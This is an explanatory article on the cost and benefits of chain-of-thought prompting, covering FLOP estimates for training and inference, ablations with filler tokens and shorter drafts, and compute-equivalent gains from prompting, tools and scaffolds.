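# What reasoning prompts cost, and what cheap AI gains mean for the race in computing power

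## What does a reasoning prompt do, and what does it cost?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People can often get a better answer from it by changing how they ask, and the best-known change is to ask for the working as well as the result. This request takes seconds to type and doesn't change the model, but it makes the answer longer, which takes more computing.

### How a language model writes

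The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. It chooses them from a fixed list, which had 50,257 entries in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Most of the rest of the model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights.

To write, the program turns the text so far into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the parameters through many layers. This produces a probability for every token on the list. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Each round of this calculation is called a forward pass, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes.

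The parameters get their values in training. Most of training is pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual token a little more probable. Shorter rounds of training come later, for example to make the model follow instructions. The developer then stops changing the parameters and puts the model into use, a stage researchers call inference.

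A prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so it changes the output by changing the input, without altering the model's parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, typically placed 10 to 100 solved examples of a task before a new question. GPT-3 did better on the question with "no gradient updates or fine-tuning", meaning no further training. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes this as a way to activate knowledge that the model picked up in pre-training. Drawing out an ability that a trained model has but a plain question does not reveal is generally called elicitation.

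### The same question, asked two ways

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the reasoning prompt its name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes in ordinary language before its final answer.

The paper's opening example is a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. In one version, the prompt begins with a different problem, about tennis balls, and gives only the final answer to it. The model copies the pattern and gives only a final answer for the apples, 27, which is wrong. In the other version, the tennis-ball problem includes its working (five balls, plus two cans of three, makes eleven). The model then writes that using 20 of the 23 apples leaves 3, and that 6 more make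 9, which is correct. The wording of the apple question and the model's parameters are the same in both versions.

When the model answers directly, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition in the passes up to the point where it writes the number. When it shows its working, it writes down the 3, and later passes can use it. An intermediate mistake would carry forward in the same way. The benefit could come from the extra passes or from the content of the steps, and Wei and colleagues tested this question separately.

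The direct answer has four words and the correct, worked answer has 37, about nine times as many, counting each number and sign as a word.

A user can also get this behaviour without solved examples, just by asking a chatbot to report its intermediate steps, as Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?* explains. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being asked.

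### One-time cost and running cost

One-time costs and running costs are easy to confuse. A one-time cost, usually for extra training, comes before anyone uses the technique, while a running cost comes with every answer.

Wei and colleagues' prompt took little work to set up. They wrote eight worked examples by hand, used the same eight on four of their five sets of mathematics problems, and did no training. The older way to get written reasoning out of a model was to train it on a large set of worked solutions, which they point out is expensive to produce. Their prompt does add a running cost to every question, because the model has to read and write more tokens.

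To compare the two kinds of cost, it helps to have a common unit. Researchers use the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan and colleagues give two approximations that the field still relies on. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training text. Then:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × the number of tokens written

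The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training includes this forward pass, followed by a backward pass through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which adds 4 and makes 6.

These rules of thumb leave things out, most importantly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. A token late in a long text has more tokens before it, so it takes more computation than the 2N rule gives. Kaplan and colleagues have a fuller formula with an extra term that grows with the length of the text. They dropped the term because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long, short compared with the width of their models (how many numbers stand for each token inside the model). On their formula, attention takes as much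 computation as everything else together once the text is twelve times as long as the model is wide. For a model with a width of 8,192, a plausible figure at 70 billion parameters, that happens at about 98,000 tokens. Attention adds about 0.2% at 200 tokens and about 10% at 10,000. The short formula is therefore accurate enough for the apples example, but its estimate is too low for a model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

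The short formula also leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) uses a more careful count, with one calculation over the whole prompt and then one for each new token, at a length that grows by one each time. The model caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. But it still has to process the prompt once, and a token it reads goes through the same parameters as a token it writes. If a reasoning prompt includes eight worked examples that come to 600 tokens, reading them may take more computation than writing the chain of thought. A service that puts the same examples in front of every question can avoid most of this computation by keeping the cached results, and using a one-line instruction to show the working instead of examples avoids nearly all of it.

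Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, N should be the number of parameters used per token, which can be far below the advertised size.

### What 180 extra tokens cost

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training it takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

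Writing one token takes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4e11, FLOP, so a 20-token answer takes 2.8e12 FLOP. If a reasoning prompt lengthens the answer to 200 tokens, the total rises to 2.8e13 FLOP. The increase of about 2.5e13 FLOP is nine times the compute used for the original answer and four trillionths of the compute used for training.

The last column below converts tokens to money at a current price. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The column gives only an idea of the scale, because Luna is not the model in the example and a price is not the same as a cost.

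| Answers, each 180 tokens longer | Added computing (FLOP) | Share of training compute | Added charge at $1.20 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5e13 | 4 trillionths | $0.0002 |
| 1 million | 2.5e19 | 4 millionths | $216 |
| 2.5 billion | 6.3e22 | 1% | $540,000 |
| 250 billion | 6.3e24 | 100% | $54 million |

Someone who asks 100 questions a day would pay about $8 more a year to use the prompt, so the better answers only have to be worth that much to them.

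A mass service sits much further down the table. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) said that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If the example model had answered all of them, and each answer had grown by 180 tokens, each day's extra tokens would have used 1% of the compute that training took, and the total would have matched training in about a hundred days. Nobody would run a service exactly this way, since many messages need no reasoning and the extra text would be wasted on them. Wei and colleagues saw little or no gain on the easiest problems, which take a single step.

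Running a model has used as much computation as training it once the model has written three times as many tokens as it trained on, which here means 45 trillion tokens. The model's size doesn't affect this, because N appears in both formulas and cancels out. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the company's traffic at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a month a year earlier. At that rate, Google processes 45 trillion tokens in about ten hours. The comparison is loose, because Google's total covers many models of different sizes and probably includes text that they read as well as text that they write, but the total is far enough above 45 trillion to allow for a fair amount of correction.

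A developer could also seek the same improvement through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applies the 6N rule to this kind of training. By that rule, training the 70-billion-parameter model once on 7,500 worked solutions of 200 tokens each would take about 6.3e17 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the original training run. The reasoning prompt adds that much compute after only 25,000 answers. But the fine-tuned model would still write out its working, so the developer would need the extra compute for each answer as well as the compute for fine-tuning.

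FLOP also don't measure how long users wait. The model writes its tokens one after another, so an answer ten times as long takes roughly ten times as long to write. Scientific American describes a more elaborate method, from researchers at MIT, that increased response time from about five seconds to five minutes. Dilek Hakkani-Tur, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who works on conversational systems, told the magazine that the delay makes no sense for some uses.

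Developers have long taken these costs into account. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) observed that a single use of a model takes very little compute compared with training it, but that all the uses over its lifetime often take much more. They expected companies to keep widely used products cheap to run and to save the heavier methods for internal work or a few customers. Reasoning models have since reached mass products, so that forecast now looks too cautious, but companies still have an incentive to keep running costs down. One way to do so is to train a smaller model on more text. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that the compute needed per token in a short text is proportional to the size of the model, so a smaller model of the same quality saves compute on every answer but needs more for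 training.

People disagree about whether gains of this kind make large stocks of chips less decisive or more valuable. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on one benchmark of reasoning over long texts, models with roughly a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. That can be seen as a way for developers with few chips to catch up, or as a reason to want more chips, since generating the extra tokens takes chips too.

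## Does chain of thought work because it uses more computing?

Experiments since 2022 suggest that the gain from written reasoning usually depends on the content of the steps as well as the extra computing. If extra computing were the whole explanation, any extra tokens would do, even a row of dots. The experiments also suggest that a model often needs some extra tokens before answering a problem with several steps, but that models often write more than the problem requires.

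### The first results

In 2022 Wei and colleagues tried their worked examples on several models, the largest being Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that mostly take several steps, PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the working. Including the working also raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, but left it at 94.1% on problems that take a single step.

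Small models used more computing on each answer when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did not become more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM fell slightly on GSM8K, from 4.9% to 4.1%. Wei and colleagues read what small models wrote and found fluent but illogical reasoning.

Chain of thought can work without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then called the model a second time to extract the final answer from its reasoning. This raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, and that of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 10.4% to 40.7%. The OpenAI model scored 48.7% with eight worked examples, but only 15.6% with eight examples that left out the working.

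Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 different opening sentences on MultiArith, where text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% without any. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7% and plain "Let's think" gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. The sentence evidently has to invite reasoning, but such sentences probably also produce longer answers, so this comparison can't show whether the gain comes from the length of the answer or its content.

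The gain also depends on the subject. On a set of common-sense questions, text-davinci-002 scored 64.6% with the instruction and 68.8% without it. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests on 20 datasets, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did almost equally well with and without a chain of thought unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Extra computing alone seems unlikely to explain a gain concentrated in problems where people also write down intermediate results.

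### Replacing the working with something else

Wei and colleagues tested the possible explanations by changing what their worked examples contained. This was an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. The scores below are for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a collection of word problems, many with only one or two steps.

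| What the model writes | What the test isolates | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Starting point | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Full working, then answer | The complete method | 14.3% | 57.9% |
| Equation, then answer | Whether writing the equation is enough | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | Whether extra computing is enough | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then full working | Whether the examples only help the model use what it already knows | 6.1% | 43.6% |

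The equation gave about half the gain on MAWPS and none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard for the model to turn directly into an equation. In one of their examples, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 for the total and answered 6. It took a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points, and it also got the sum wrong (the expression happens to equal 9, the right answer). When it wrote out the full working, it first found that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get 9.

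To test whether extra computing alone explains the gains from chain of thought, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write dots instead of working, one for each character in the equation. Its score did not improve, and they concluded that extra computing by itself is not why chain of thought works. But the test was weaker than it looks, because LaMDA probably got much less extra computing from the dots than from a chain of thought. An equation is much shorter than the full working. The equation for the apples problem, "23 - 20 + 6", has 11 characters, while the worked answer has 37 words and signs. Several dots may also count as one token.

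Placing the working after the answer avoids this weakness. The model writes roughly the same amount of text at a similar running cost, but the text comes too late to affect the answer. In this test, the score didn't change from the starting point. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether worked examples simply help a model draw on knowledge from pre-training, and this result counts against that idea. It also means the total computing spent on a response doesn't determine its quality, since tokens can only help with what the model writes after them.

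Two simple puzzles gave clearer results than the word problems. When LaMDA had to join the last letters of a first name and a surname, it scored 5.8% with a direct answer, 7.2% with dots and 77.5% with a chain of thought. When it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it, the scores were 49.0%, 50.7% and 99.6%. Guessing would score about 50%. Both puzzles require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it can write down in a chain of thought but not in a row of dots.

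### What models can do with dots

LaMDA was a weak model by later standards. Even when it wrote out its reasoning, it failed six out of seven GSM8K problems, so better models might benefit from the dots even though it didn't.

Researchers call such tokens filler tokens. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that also accounted for length. For each question, the researchers collected 100 chains of thought, then replaced the reasoning with filler, increasing its length in five-token steps from zero to the length of the longest chain. The commercial models of the time still gained nothing from the filler. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well on common benchmarks with filler and with direct answers, but warns against assuming the same of larger models.

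*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) showed that the warning was justified. It tested filler on two large models with openly available parameters, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was a short chain of equations: if ab is 51 and da is twice ab minus 21, what is three times da minus 79? The models had to answer without writing any working. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Neither model had been through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

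The gain was smaller on other tasks. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is Mozart's age at death plus 93?", but only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them. Another large model, Qwen 3, gained four percentage points on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition.

The effect of extra tokens depends on their order and position, not only their number. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but DeepSeek V3 scored about ten points lower on the Mozart type of question when the sequences were scrambled. Filler placed before the question takes about as much computing to process, but it didn't help at all, because a model can't work on a question it hasn't read yet.

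Brauer and colleagues also found intermediate results, such as the value of da in the example above, in the numbers that the model stores at the positions of the dots. They then copied the stored numbers for 100 dots from one question into the model's work on another. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in about 6% it became the answer to the first question. The model was therefore using the dots.

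Even so, the computation with filler differed from written reasoning. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the steps of the problem in successive layers during the single pass before its answer. With filler, it used the same order of layers but spread the steps over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

This fits the way a language model works. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Dots let the model do more work in parallel, but any calculation that runs from layer to layer still has to finish within the same number of layers. Writing a result down removes that limit. When the model writes the 3 in the apples problem, the 3 enters at the first layer on the next pass, and the calculation can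 continue from there.

As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, whether the token is a dot or a meaningful word. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 100 dots take about 7.4e12 FLOP, the same as 100 tokens of careful reasoning. Even the gain from dots may not be due entirely to the computing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the most useful kind of filler differed from model to model, and notes that inserting tokens also changes positions and attention patterns.

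### How short can the working be?

The content of the working matters, but not every word of it necessarily does. Wei and colleagues had already tried a terser set of worked examples. With these, LaMDA scored 11.1% on GSM8K, against 14.3% with the usual examples, but it did slightly better on MAWPS.

Later models can reason with much less text. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step in at most five words per step, and gave them examples in that style. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops and now has 12, and the model must work out how many he gave away. Instead of the usual numbered list of full sentences, the model writes only "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

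On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 53.3% with a direct answer, 95.4% with a chain of thought of about 205 tokens, and 91.1% with a short draft of about 44 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6%, 95.8% and 91.4%, with similar lengths. The drafts therefore achieved 86 to 90% of the gain with about a fifth of the tokens, and GPT-4o's average response time fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.0. Accuracy was just over 4 points lower than with the full chain of thought, but this roughly doubled the number of wrong answers, from between 4 and 5 in a hundred to about 9, so whether the savings are worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be.

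On some tasks, writing less did not reduce accuracy. When asked whether sentences about sport were plausible, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.2% using 189 tokens in the usual style and 97.3% using 14 tokens in draft style.

The method depends heavily on its examples. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% on GSM8K with drafts, barely better than answering directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little text in this style during training. They also found larger losses in models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, dropped from 70.7% to 52.5% even with the examples.

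Shorter steps also may not make an answer shorter, because a model can write more of them. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* and tested the draft instruction without examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, wrote nearly twice as many tokens on GSM8K with the instruction as with an ordinary request to think step by step. It also wrote more on the three other sets of mathematics problems. Gong and colleagues counted tokens, not steps, so the extra tokens could have come from something else, such as the model's efforts to obey the word limit. They were also promoting a rival method, and testing without examples put the draft instruction at a disadvantage.

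In *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the draft instruction to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and its GSM8K score fell from 91.4% to 67.9%. Their draft prompts averaged only 112 tokens including the question, which left little room for worked examples.

| Model and source | Examples in prompt | Chain of thought: GSM8K score, tokens | Draft: GSM8K score, tokens |
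|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | 95.4%, 205 | 91.1%, 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | 95.8%, 190 | 91.4%, 40 |
| GPT-4o (Xu and colleagues) | No | 94.8%, 278 | 84.4%, 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Xu and colleagues) | No | 90.4%, 249 | 65.5%, 74 |
| o3-mini (Gong and colleagues) | No | 96.0%, 422 | 95.4%, 806 |
| QwQ-32B (Gong and colleagues) | No | 94.0%, 1,562 | 52.0%, 682 |
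| Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | Apparently not | 91.4%, 299 | 67.9%, 51 |

The loss also varies with the task. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 72.8% to 43.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 62.1% to 60.4% on science questions from MMLU, where the model wrote about a tenth as much. That fits the earlier finding that a chain of thought adds little on MMLU.

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding notes to the prompt. Their program stores notes on how to solve various kinds of problem, then looks up those that suit the new question. With the notes, Qwen2.5-7B got back to 89.3% on GSM8K while writing 187 tokens instead of 299, and it finished in about two thirds of the time, not counting the search for notes. But the prompt was about 1,160 tokens long, compared with 96 for the ordinary chain of thought. Reading a prompt is fast because the model can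 process all of it at once, but it still takes computing. Counting both kinds of token, the model processed 3.4 times as many as with the ordinary chain of thought, so by the rule of thumb it used over three times as much computing.

### Leaving out "wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning models write far longer chains of thought, and much of the text consists of checking and second thoughts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek derived from its larger R1. Across about 6,000 responses, words such as "wait", "hmm", "however" and "alternatively" appeared an average of 106 times per response. Wrong responses had twice as many as correct ones. That alone doesn't show that the words do harm, since a hard problem could cause both the hesitation and the mistake.

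Ding and colleagues therefore stopped the model from writing these words by changing the probabilities from which the program picks each token, without further training. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average response shrank by about 1,200 tokens from 3,760, and the score fell from 79.2% to 77.7%. Across all six sets of mathematics problems, the scores in the paper average 41.5% with the words and 40.9% without them, for 32% fewer tokens. (The paper's own averages, 43.9% and 44.0%, do not match its six scores.) Skipping the model's whole thinking stage lowered the MATH500 score further, to 72.3%.

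One reason so little was lost may be that one "wait" tends to lead to more. When the researchers inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. In one of their examples, the model had already worked out the correct result but kept checking it until it ran out of room. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues had seen a model reach the right answer, carry on reasoning and change it to a wrong one.

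However, the test conditions probably favoured short answers. Ding and colleagues cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, and the unaltered model averaged 7,410 on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. Many of its responses must have reached or nearly reached the limit, so it lost marks for not finishing. With a higher limit, some of the second thoughts might have led to correct answers. Even under this limit, the AIME score fell from 21.8% to 20.1% without the words. The experiment also covers only mathematics and one very small model.

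## How can a prompting gain be measured in training compute?

Percentage points are a poor way to compare techniques tested on different problems. In 2022 chain-of-thought prompting added 39 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K. On the easier MAWPS benchmark it added only 14, but PaLM already solved 79% of those problems and could have gained at most 21. It isn't obvious which of these improvements is larger, or how either compares with the benefit of giving a model a calculator.

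One way to measure a prompting gain is to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques that people apply to a model after its main training. These included prompts, tools such as a web browser, ways of choosing among several answers, short extra rounds of training on better data, and scaffolds, which are programs that manage a model's prompts, memory and repeated attempts.

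### From test scores to training compute

The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match a technique's improvement. Davidson and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
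3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first: CEG = C′/C.

If a prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, and a model without the prompt would need five times the training compute to score 60%, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5. The definition assumes that developers divide their training compute between a larger model and more text in the way that gives the best performance.

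The third step is the difficult one, because finding C′ exactly would require training larger and larger models until one matched the improved score. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on scores in other papers, which usually cover only a few model sizes. They therefore looked for cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. Because the larger model still fell short of p*, the ratio of its training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the CEG.

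For example, the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion did without them. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the larger version took 26 times as much training compute. The CEG of the examples is therefore more than 26, but we can't tell how much more because there was no larger GPT-3 to compare.

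Where they had no such pair, they sometimes estimated the CEG from the trend in the scores. One technique improved a verifier, a model that judges proposed solutions to mathematics problems so that a program can submit the best one. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, added about 8 points. In the same experiments, a model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

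The table gives five of their estimates. LATS is a scaffold that generates many partial solutions, tests them and continues from the promising ones. Toolformer is a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools.

| Technique | Comparison behind the estimate | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of a plain answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | PaLM 62B with it, 540B without (GSM8K) | over 9 | none | up to 10× |
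| Few-shot prompting (solved examples) | GPT-3 6.7B with it, 175B without (SuperGLUE) | over 26 | none | 5–50× |
| LATS agent | GPT-3.5 with it, GPT-4 without (programming) | over 10 | none | about 80× |
| Verification | GPT-3 6B with it, 175B without (GSM8K) | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Toolformer | 6B model with tools, GPT-3 175B without (facts, mathematics, dates) | over 20 | about 0.1% | 1× |

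These 2023 estimates are for models that are now old. They don't carry over to reasoning models, which have no comparable plain answer to measure the gain against. In a later newsletter, Epoch AI put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks and described the 2023 figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

The LATS figure is especially uncertain. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the factor of 10 between them is an estimate. The result also depends on which GPT-4 score one uses. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos list four papers that tested GPT-4 without a scaffold on the same programming problems, with scores of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, well ahead of the lowest score and about level with the highest.

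### What the prompt saved on PaLM

The estimate for chain of thought comes from experiments by Wei and colleagues. On GSM8K, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored 9.6% when it answered directly and 29.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. The model with 540 billion parameters scored 17.9% with direct answers. Prompting the smaller model to write out its reasoning therefore raised its score more than making it almost nine times larger would have.

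According to Davidson and colleagues, Google trained all three models on 780 billion tokens. The rule from the first section, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives:

- 62B model: 6 × 62 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP
- 540B model: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The ratio is 8.7, rounded to 9 in the paper. On this one test, eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score more than an additional 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training did.

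The running cost looks very different. In the examples that Wei and colleagues put in their prompts, the reasoning was up to ten times as long as the answer, so Davidson and colleagues assume that a chain of thought can make an answer up to ten times as expensive. Taking a direct answer as one unit of length, parameters times tokens gives:

- 62B model with a chain of thought: 62 × 10 = 620
- 540B model with a direct answer: 540 × 1 = 540

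The smaller model needs about 15% more compute per answer than the larger one. By these figures, the prompt saved a lot of training compute but no inference compute.

This calculation leaves out the question, which both models have to read. In the apples problem, the question has 22 words, the direct answer 4 and the worked answer 37. Counting words as tokens, the smaller model processes 59 tokens and the larger one 26, which gives 62 × 59 = 3,658 against 540 × 26 = 14,040. (This still excludes the worked examples in the prompt, which a service can cache.) With the question included, the smaller model takes about a quarter as much compute as the larger one.

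However, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM was not trained efficiently. Davidson and colleagues point out that Google used too little text for a model of its size, so it doesn't meet the condition of efficient training in their definition. Their rule of thumb for efficient training sets the number of tokens at about twice the square root of the training compute. By that rule, the same compute should have been used to train a model of about 130 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens. Such a model would probably have scored higher than 17.9% with direct answers, which would make the CEG of the prompt smaller. It would also have needed much less compute to run. With the question included, its direct answer to the apples problem comes to about 130 × 26 = 3,380, slightly less than the 3,658 of the 62-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought. The two corrections nearly cancel out, and the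 prompt again saves no inference compute.

The same rule shows when a technique saves compute on each answer. If developers train efficiently, model size and the amount of training text both grow with the square root of training compute. A model with 9 times the training compute therefore has only 3 times the parameters and uses 3 times the compute for each token it generates. Ignoring the compute used to process the question, a technique that multiplies the compute per answer by 10 would need a CEG above 100 to use less compute than a larger model of equal ability. In a family like PaLM, where every model was trained on the same amount of text, the CEG would only need to be above 10.

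LATS uses 80 times the compute of a plain answer for a gain of over 10, and verification uses 200 times for a gain of over 26. On these figures from the table, both are far from either threshold, but the gains are lower bounds and the true values could be much higher. Toolformer is the only one of the five that clearly saves compute in both training and use, although its figure of 1× for compute per answer appears to leave out the computing done by the search engine and the other tools.

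### Larger models gain more from reasoning

The CEG of a prompt isn't a fixed property of the prompt. On GSM8K, it changes completely with the size of PaLM:

| Size of PaLM | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | below 1 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 | over 9 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 | no larger PaLM to compare |

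OpenAI's models show the same pattern. A chain of thought slightly lowered the GSM8K scores of the three smaller versions that Wei and colleagues tested, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters, but raised the score of the 175-billion-parameter version from 15.6% to 46.9%.

Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to find out why size matters. Twenty reflected a misunderstanding of the problem, 18 left out one step, and 7 had other faults. The largest PaLM got many of the same problems right. One was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from a wire 4 feet long. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, then divided by 6 and got 8. Both models wrote out their reasoning, but only the larger one was capable enough for this to help. A reasoning prompt can therefore depend on the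 training compute that its CEG seems to replace.

Because the gain changes with model size, the result also depends on how one defines the measure. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute the plain model would need to match one with the technique, but they note that one could equally ask how much less compute a model with the technique would need to match the plain one. The second question can be answered fairly clearly for the largest PaLM, whose direct score of 17.9% lies between the scores that the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models reached with a chain of thought. A straight line between those two scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, suggests that a model of about 24 billion parameters, about 23 times smaller, could have matched it. The first question gave a figure of over 9 for the same prompt on the same test.

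Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the model size used in the original paper and did not extrapolate to larger models. The gains from other AI improvements also change with scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less training compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large.

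### The choice of test

The headline figures come from tests on which the techniques did well. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the pair of models that gave the highest CEG. They also warn that researchers may choose tests that suit their methods, and may be more likely to include a larger model for comparison when their method beats it.

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on ten sets of arithmetic and common-sense problems. The 62-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought beat the 540-billion-parameter model without one on only three of them: GSM8K, MAWPS and a set of questions about whether sentences about sport are plausible. On SVAMP, a set of word problems, the chain of thought lowered the smaller model's score from 48.2% to 46.7%. On ASDiv, it raised the score from 58.7% to 61.9%, still far below the larger model's 72.1%. A straight-line interpolation between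 the two models' scores without a chain of thought puts the ASDiv improvement at about 1.7 times the training compute.

Results for other techniques are just as uneven. Toolformer has a CEG of over 20 on factual questions but showed no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools is a translation system. The highest CEG in the paper's summary, over 3,900, is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. That figure is based on how often people preferred the model's responses, which the training was meant to improve. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests.

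Davidson and colleagues checked their estimate for chain of thought in an appendix, using data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They compared models with 52 and 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests and drew a straight line through the scores for direct answers. On seven of the tests, the CEG at 52 billion parameters was between 1.2 and 2. They suggest these gains were much smaller because most of the tests involved little mathematics or symbol manipulation, and because the models had probably been trained on more text for their size than the PaLM models.

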